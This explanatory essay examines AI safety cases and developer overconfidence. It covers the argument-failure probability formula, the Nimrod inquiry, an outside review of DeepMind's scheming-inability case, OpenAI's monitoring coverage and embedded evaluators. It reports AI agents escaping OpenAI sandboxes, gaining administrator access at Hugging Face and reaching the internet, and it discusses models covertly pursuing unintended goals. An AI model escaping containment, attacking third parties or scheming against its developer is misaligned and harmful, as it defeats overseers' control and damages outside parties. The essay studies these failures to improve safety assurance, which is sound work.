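Feakins and colleagues at the University of York accept that safety cases could be useful for AI but think AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and update it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly describe a document that a developer writes at the end to justify a release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. An AI developer too often argues that its model is safe because it looked for problems and didn't find any.

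Developers can't cite the method's record in aviation as a reason to trust AI safety cases if those cases leave out what made the method work elsewhere. Feakins and colleagues warn that the result could be "paper safety", in which a company fills in a document to confirm a decision it has already made. They also list 13 examples of research and company policy on AI safety cases and note that none of the work they cite has been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves quickly.

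The July attack supports their main point. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A developer that writes safety cases only for releases would not have written one for that model.

The comparison with aircraft is less convincing in another respect. Engineers choose the shape and material of an engine part and can calculate the load it will bear. AI developers don't choose a model's abilities in this way and often discover them only through tests, so for now their arguments will have to rely more on tests. But developers do make some design decisions that belong in a safety case, such as whether to remove dangerous biology from the training data. Feakins and colleagues include such decisions in their example, but it is also only a sketch and covers just two dangers.

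Goemans and colleagues present their template as an attempt to write down an argument that developers already rely on without stating it, not as a guarantee of safety. They expect even an imperfect version to make the reasoning more rigorous and to reveal exactly where people disagree. One of the York group's own criticisms supports this reply. Feakins and colleagues noticed that the template cites plans for monitoring, revision and emergency shutdown as evidence for its claim about new kinds of attack, but gives no argument connecting the two. They could spot the omission because the template sets out each step separately.

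The missing step is that the plans are enough only if the developer can detect and stop an attack before it does serious damage. Stating this condition lets anyone check it against the record. In July, agents had administrator-level access at Hugging Face more than a week before OpenAI linked the attack to them.

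## Overconfidence in safety cases and what it does to decisions

A developer can write a clear, well-organized safety case and still be overconfident in it. Overconfidence means placing more confidence in a claim than the evidence warrants, which is different from being wrong. It shows when claims fail more often than the developer's stated confidence implies. If a developer gives a sandbox a 95% chance of holding, it should expect one failure in 20, so a single escape doesn't prove that the estimate was too high. A developer that declares a system certainly safe after one afternoon of testing is overconfident even if nothing ever goes wrong.

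### What a record of predictions would reveal

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare a safety case to a weather forecast. If a forecaster's promises of sun have been wrong one time in 20, and the future resembles the past, people can be 95% confident in the next promise. A developer that claims 95% confidence in its safety case needs a similar track record to justify it.

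If a developer makes 40 safety claims over two years, each with 95% confidence, it should expect about two to fail. If eight fail, bad luck is probably not the explanation. Assuming the claims are independent, a developer that was right 95% of the time would have eight or more failures in fewer than one in 1,000 such records. Three failures would be too few to conclude much.

A record like this is hard to build for the claims that matter most. A developer that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 would need tens of thousands of similar systems to check that number. But it can check the smaller predictions the estimate depends on, such as whether a sandbox will withstand next week's test or how many planted attacks a monitor will catch. If those predictions keep turning out wrong, there is little reason to trust the estimate.

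OpenAI estimated that very little of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored, but METR and Redwood Research later questioned that figure. They also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the company's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. One doubtful estimate isn't enough to show overconfidence; outsiders would also need OpenAI's other estimates, including the ones that turned out right.

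### The chance that the argument is wrong

The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg pointed out a related mistake in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When scientists calculate that a disaster has a tiny probability, the number is only the probability if their argument is sound. The total risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound).

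Suppose that a safety case puts the risk of a severe accident at one in 10,000. The argument has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 5%. The total is

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002595,

or about 1 in 385, which is 26 times the risk that the developer claimed. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. A flawed argument doesn't mean that the accident will happen, since in this example the system is still safe 95% of the time. It only means that the developer no longer has a good reason for the one in 10,000.

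Changing one number at a time shows what would help:

| Change to the example | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 385 |
| The claimed risk falls to one in a million | 1 in 400 |
| The chance of a flaw falls to 1% | About 1 in 1,670 |
| The risk if the argument is flawed falls to 0.5% | About 1 in 2,900 |
| The chance of a flaw rises to 20% | About 1 in 100 |

Making the claimed risk 100 times smaller achieves almost nothing. The developer does better by having someone check the argument, or by adding a safeguard that still works if the argument is wrong.

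Ord and his coauthors distinguish flaws in the theory, in the model and in the calculation. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 made a mistake in the theory when they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would barely react. It did react, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as predicted. In a safety case for an agent, the theory might be that only a deceptive agent can do severe harm. The model might be a practice network that differs from a real one, and the calculation might include a scoring program with a bug.

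The 5% figures in the formula are assumptions, because nobody has measured how often AI safety cases contain serious flaws, so the formula can't establish that a particular system has a risk of 1 in 385. It still shows that a developer can't honestly claim a risk of 1 in 10,000 unless it is also extremely sure of its reasoning.

### Looking for good news

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in a 2011 critique of safety cases that the task itself contributes to overconfidence. She says confirmation bias leads people who have to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is and give less attention to evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

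Even an honest team can produce this bias. Suppose a team runs 100 tests for dangerous abilities, the agent really has the ability in 20 of them, and faulty test software reverses one result in ten. The team sees 26 alarming results, of which 18 are real and eight are false. It checks all 26 carefully and clears the eight false ones. It doesn't check the 74 reassuring results, two of which are wrong. Each check was reasonable, but both of the remaining errors make the agent look safer than it is.

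Commercial pressure makes this worse, because checking reassuring results takes time and can only delay the product. A manager who reads the case after promising customers a model by Friday is likely to demand more evidence from the colleague who wants to stop than from the one who wants to go ahead.

Developers can also count the same evidence several times, much as they can mistake safeguards with a common weakness for independent ones. Suppose the odds that an agent lacks a dangerous ability start out even and double with each test it fails. Five independent failures would raise the probability that it lacks the ability to 97%. If the five tests all measure nearly the same thing, the probability is closer to the 67% that a single failure would give. Someone who reads that the agent failed all five tests can't tell which figure is right without knowing how much the tests overlap.

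### The Nimrod safety case

The best-documented example of misplaced confidence in a safety case is the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had finished the aircraft's safety case only the year before.

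In the Nimrod Review (2009), the report of an official inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave found that most of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems handed over its part of the safety case with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, and didn't make this clear to its customer. The long record was also weaker evidence than it looked, because engineers had added air-to-air refueling after the Nimrod entered service, and part of the record predated that change.

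Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. This is unusually direct evidence that a bad safety case can lead to deaths, although it is one inquiry's judgment about one accident. People already believed the aircraft was safe before the safety case was written, and it gave them little reason to reconsider. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases" so that writers would start by looking for danger.

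### An outside review of DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could only cause such harm if it were as stealthy as the best humans and had at least basic situational awareness, which roughly means understanding its own circumstances. According to DeepMind's tests, the model lacked the abilities it would need.

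Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for flaws in this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for stating several doubts about it, which most developers don't do, but they found many gaps.

Some of the gaps concerned what the case covered. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which includes a loss of more than $1 billion from a single incident. It also hadn't specified whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the system included tools and long-term memory. These details matter because an argument that is convincing for a model that 50 researchers use in a chat window can be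 much less convincing for one that edits Android's code.

The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had supported it partly by arguing that normal oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. But in July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers and caused losses of over $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed bad code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both failures happened without concealment, because someone could change an important system and the usual checks failed.

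These examples are less decisive than they seem. Both were accidents, while DeepMind's safety case is about a model that causes harm on purpose, and people might notice deliberate sabotage more easily. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike's meets it, though, and a model could deliberately imitate such an accident with a single bad update. DeepMind would need to explain why that wouldn't work.

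The reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did badly on the stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked the stealth it would need in real use. The tests of situational awareness had the same problem. The stealth tests also overlapped, so they provided less independent evidence than the same number of separate tests would have, and DeepMind hadn't proved that the model was trying its best.

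The reviewers showed that a careful argument by capable people had gaps, and that outsiders could find them in about four person-months with little help from DeepMind. They didn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, or even that DeepMind was overconfident, since DeepMind gave no probability that anyone could check. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a real decision, which is harsh if it was an experiment. They also set out to find faults, as Leveson recommends, and people who do that may exaggerate the faults they find.

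### How misplaced confidence changes a decision

In September 2026, OpenAI argued that the pace of AI progress should increasingly depend on confidence in safety. This policy is sensible if the confidence is accurate, but it means that any overconfidence directly affects what the company releases.

Suppose a company's rule is to release a model if the risk of a severe accident is below one in 1,000. If the estimate in the safety case is one in 10,000, the model qualifies for release. But the estimate rises to one in 385 when the company includes the 5% chance that the safety case is flawed, so it should wait. Ignoring the chance of a flaw could also lead a customer to give an agent access to live payments instead of a practice copy.

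Overconfidence also makes a second safeguard look like a waste of money. Suppose that the accident would cost $10 billion. At one in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 million, so a company that believes its safety case won't pay $10 million for a backup. But suppose the backup would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5% if the argument turned out to be flawed. It would then save

0.05 × (0.05 − 0.005) × $10 billion = $22.5 million

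on average. The backup is worth more than twice its cost, and all of that value comes from a possibility that the company has ignored.

Overconfidence also slows detection, because people interpret an alarm in light of what they already believe. Suppose an alert is 50 times as likely when an agent has escaped as when it hasn't. If the staff had put the chance of an escape at 1 in 10,000, the alert should raise it to only about 0.5%, and they could reasonably ignore the alert. If they had put it at 1 in 385, the alert should raise it to about 12%, and somebody would investigate. The staff reason correctly about the alert in both cases, but in the first their initial estimate was too low.

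### OpenAI's reliance on its sandbox

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. The agents escaped anyway, with the help of previously unknown flaws. Four months later, OpenAI wrote that the attack had shown "why we should not rely on sandboxing alone" to contain highly capable models.

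OpenAI already had a second safeguard, which was to monitor the written reasoning of many of its agents. It had concentrated on employees' use of frontier models and on frontier training runs because, it explained in August, it had considered these the riskiest kinds of work. The monitors didn't run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack. OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer for risky actions on a sample of the agents' July activity and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

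OpenAI switched off other protections to see the models' full abilities, but that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches, since watching an agent doesn't make it worse at the test. The more plausible explanations for not monitoring these tests are that OpenAI trusted the sandbox, underestimated the tests' risk, or hadn't yet gotten around to monitoring them.

These explanations are hard to separate. OpenAI hasn't published any estimate from before July of how likely the sandbox was to fail, so nobody can show that it was overconfident by any particular amount. Monitoring uses a lot of computing power, which gives a company a reason to leave it off even if it doubts its sandbox. The leaders who responded to the warnings in early July also hadn't learned what another team had seen in May, so they may have missed warning signs because nobody told them rather than because they felt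 too safe.

An early outside opinion supports the first explanation. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thought OpenAI had relied on an assessment from the start of the test and should have repeated it as the agents gained new abilities. Repeating the assessment is good advice whatever the cause. But Alabi's comments appeared three days after OpenAI announced its role and a month before the detailed accounts, so he can't have known much about what its staff believed.

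*Another OpenAI sandbox failure lets AI agent reach internet, prompting training pause* (The Business Times, 2026) describes the September incident, which fits the same pattern because a sandbox failed again after OpenAI had tightened its security. But two failures can't show whether OpenAI was overconfident, since the total number of runs is unknown.

The claim that overconfidence causes accidents rests mostly on cases like these. Investigators study a safety case closely after a failure, but seldom study equally overconfident ones whose systems never failed. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare many developers whose confidence differed but whose systems and safeguards were similar, and no such comparison seems to exist for AI. The mechanisms are plausible, and the Nimrod Review documents one of them well, but nobody knows how many AI incidents better-calibrated developers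 would have avoided.

### Ten developers and one mistake

An unsafe system can reach the public even if no developer is biased. Suppose that ten developers each build a similar system, that it is in fact unsafe, and that each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

Each of the ten developers gets the answer right 80% of the time, but a mistake by any one of them puts the public at risk. The developer that goes ahead will also tend to be the most optimistic of the ten, so its safety case is a poor guide to what the group believes. If the other nine have looked at the same kind of system and held back, the tenth should take that as evidence that it has missed something, though this only works if the developers tell each other why they stopped.

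The 89% figure assumes that the ten developers make mistakes independently. If they all use the same faulty test, they all make the same mistake, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is only 20%, but if one does, all ten do. Real developers share some tests and methods, so the true figure for such a group would be somewhere between 20% and 89%.

The same thing can happen inside a single company. Suppose reviewers reject a team's safety case, and the team rewords it and resubmits it without making the system any safer. If the reviewers have an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving it each time, the team has a 67% chance of getting approval within five attempts. Reviewers should therefore see the rejected versions and ask what has changed in the system.

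A second opinion helps a great deal if it is independent. If each developer must also convince an outside reviewer with the same 20% error rate, the chance that both are wrong falls to 4% per developer, and the chance that at least one of the ten goes ahead falls to about 34%. If the reviewer repeats half the developer's mistakes because both rely on the same tests, the chances are 10% and about 65%.

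### The price of too much doubt

Extra reviews also block safe systems. If the developer and the reviewer each independently reject a safe system 20% of the time, adding the reviewer raises the chance of a wrongful rejection from 20% to 36%. Hospitals then wait longer for software that could have found flaws in their networks, and a company that made an accurate safety case loses sales to a competitor that didn't.

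A critic who dislikes a project can easily abuse the argument-failure formula in this way, by insisting that the argument has a 50% chance of being flawed. In the earlier example, that would raise the total risk to about 1 in 40, and no amount of evidence about the system would lower it very far. The critic should have to support the 50% figure just as the developer has to support 1 in 10,000. Underconfidence also shows up in a record of predictions, for example if a reviewer keeps giving sandboxes an 80% chance of holding and 99% of them hold.

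Developers may also respond to a very high standard by ignoring it. Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, thinks there is less than a 20% chance that a company could make a high-assurance safety case for AI that outperforms top human experts, if it built such AI within about four years. Proving that nobody could steal the model or that it wasn't scheming would be too hard in that time. If a company couldn't make the case, he doesn't expect it to stop, because its rivals would continue. He even thinks a company more careful than its rivals probably shouldn't stop, since it could use its own AI to reduce the danger from theirs.

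If he is right, a weaker standard could prevent more harm than a strict one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer without a safety case has a 10% chance of causing a severe accident. A strict standard would cut this to 1%, but only one developer in ten would follow it. A moderate standard would cut it to 5%, and eight in ten would follow it. The average risk is then

- strict: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%
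- moderate: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%.

The comparison reverses if a government can make everyone follow the strict standard. It could also reverse over time, because a company that gets used to passing an easy test may resist a harder one. Most AI companies probably consider themselves responsible, so Greenblatt's view that a responsible company should continue is also convenient for them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a rating of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, takes the opposite position on promises to pause. It recommends that Anthropic reverse its retreat from such promises and restore their credibility.

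### Putting numbers on confidence

One remedy is to state a degree of confidence instead of calling a system "safe". In Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, assessors first check that the argument is logically complete. They are meant to keep investigating until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. They then estimate how confident people should be in each part of the argument and combine the estimates.

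Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried this on a small fragment of the template by Goemans and colleagues for showing that an AI system can't carry out cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part, since

0.993^7 ≈ 0.95.

If a safety case depends on seven independent claims all being true, 95% confidence in each gives only about 70% confidence in the whole. A full safety case might have 50 such claims, and each would need about 99.9% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of a claim about what attackers will do next year.

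This arithmetic assumes that every part is necessary and that the parts fail independently. A developer can do better by supporting the same claim with two different arguments, because both would have to fail. If the arguments are independent and each deserves 90% confidence, together they give 99%. The developer can also make a weaker claim. For example, the claim that the chance of an attack costing more than $1 billion is below 1% is easier to defend than the claim that a system poses no cyber risk, and more useful to whoever has to decide.

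To get the numbers for a safety case, Barrett and colleagues suggest having several language models play experts who give estimates, explain them to each other and revise them. Other people can repeat this process and read the reasoning, which they can't do with an expert's private hunch. But the process can give a wrong estimate every time, and models trained on similar text may all miss the same things.

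The reviewers who later assessed DeepMind's case weighed the evidence in a structured way but didn't publish point estimates of their confidence, because they found the necessary judgments too subjective and the tests too interdependent. The two people who did the weighing thought the exercise had helped them examine the evidence, but they didn't find its results directly useful. It therefore seems best to treat a confidence figure as a way to find the weakest part of an argument, and to be suspicious of a company that quotes one to a decimal place.

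### Searching for defeaters

Looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument, counters confirmation bias more directly. Barrett and colleagues (2026) recommend that reviewers write a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case doesn't justify the decision. They wrote three against DeepMind's safety case, on the grounds that the tests couldn't establish that the model lacked the abilities they tested for, that the case relied too much on human oversight, and that testing a product can't replace checking how the company builds and runs it. A counter-case is more useful than a list of complaints because it shows which complaints would change the decision.

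They also advise reviewers to make their own judgments before reading the developer's analysis or talking to each other. Otherwise, the reviewers may all focus on the same few dangers. Judging independently takes longer, but extra reviewers add little if they repeat the first person's opinion.

A clever reviewer can always raise another doubt, so developers need to decide which doubts to investigate. The 2025 paper suggests considering how likely a doubt is to be right, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. Suppose one doubt has a 30% chance of being right and would lower confidence by 20 percentage points, while another has a 5% chance and would lower it by 50. The expected loss of confidence is six points for the first and 2.5 for the second, so the first deserves attention sooner if both take a week to resolve.

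Time is the main obstacle. One round of reviewing DeepMind's case took three months, not counting a reply from the company or a second round. A developer that releases a new model every few months could receive the criticism after it has already replaced the model. More reviewers could work faster, and starting during development would leave less to do at the end. Even so, a developer probably can't get a thorough outside review and still release a model within a month.

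### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can judge a safety case much better if they can see the evidence behind it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that more companies were having outsiders assess their models, but that these reviews were "far from independent". Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its systems, are supposed to improve on this.

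In an early trial of this, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring. The weaknesses they found are good evidence that such access is useful, but the public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while everyone else got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

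The terms of OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other groups, which thezvi quotes, are better in some respects. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish important information it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

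Other limits are harder to defend. Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's tests of model behavior, can't publish its results about models that the company uses only internally, such as the one that did most of the damage in July. METR will examine a single large training run, which is narrower than what it proposed. thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and that the access falls well short of what Altman promised in September. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also see the terms as a retreat. They know the company well but have a dispute with it.

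Embedding can also weaken evaluators' independence, because those who spend months with a team may come to share its assumptions. A group that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its criticism. The earlier arithmetic suggests that a reviewer who repeats half of a developer's mistakes is far less useful than one whose mistakes are independent. Evaluators should be able to design some of their own tests instead of only checking the company's.

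### Writing predictions down beforehand

Recording predictions is the easiest of these remedies, and the only one that measures overconfidence directly. Before a test, the people responsible write down what they expect, how likely they think it is and what would count as being wrong, and they can't change the entry afterwards. A record made in advance is better evidence than a later reconstruction, because people who know the result tend to remember having expected it. OpenAI's replay of the July attack would have been more convincing if the company had recorded a forecast beforehand.

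A simple score can show whether the stated confidence was right. One common score is −ln p, where p is the probability someone gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. Suppose a sandbox holds in nine tests out of ten. A team that gave it a 90% chance of holding in each test would average 0.33, while a team that gave it 99.9% would average 0.69. The second team scored better on the nine successes but much worse on the failure, because it had been almost certain the sandbox would hold. Ten tests are too few to judge a team fairly, so the team needs to keep a record over a long time.

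Teams can still cheat by predicting only easy things or by publishing only their successes. An embedded evaluator could prevent this by choosing the questions and keeping a record of the answers. Before the next sandbox test, for example, the evaluator could ask OpenAI's staff to predict how likely an agent is to reach the internet, how long a monitor will take to raise an alert, and how long it will take somebody to stop the run. It would be very useful to know what the staff would have predicted the day before the September incident.
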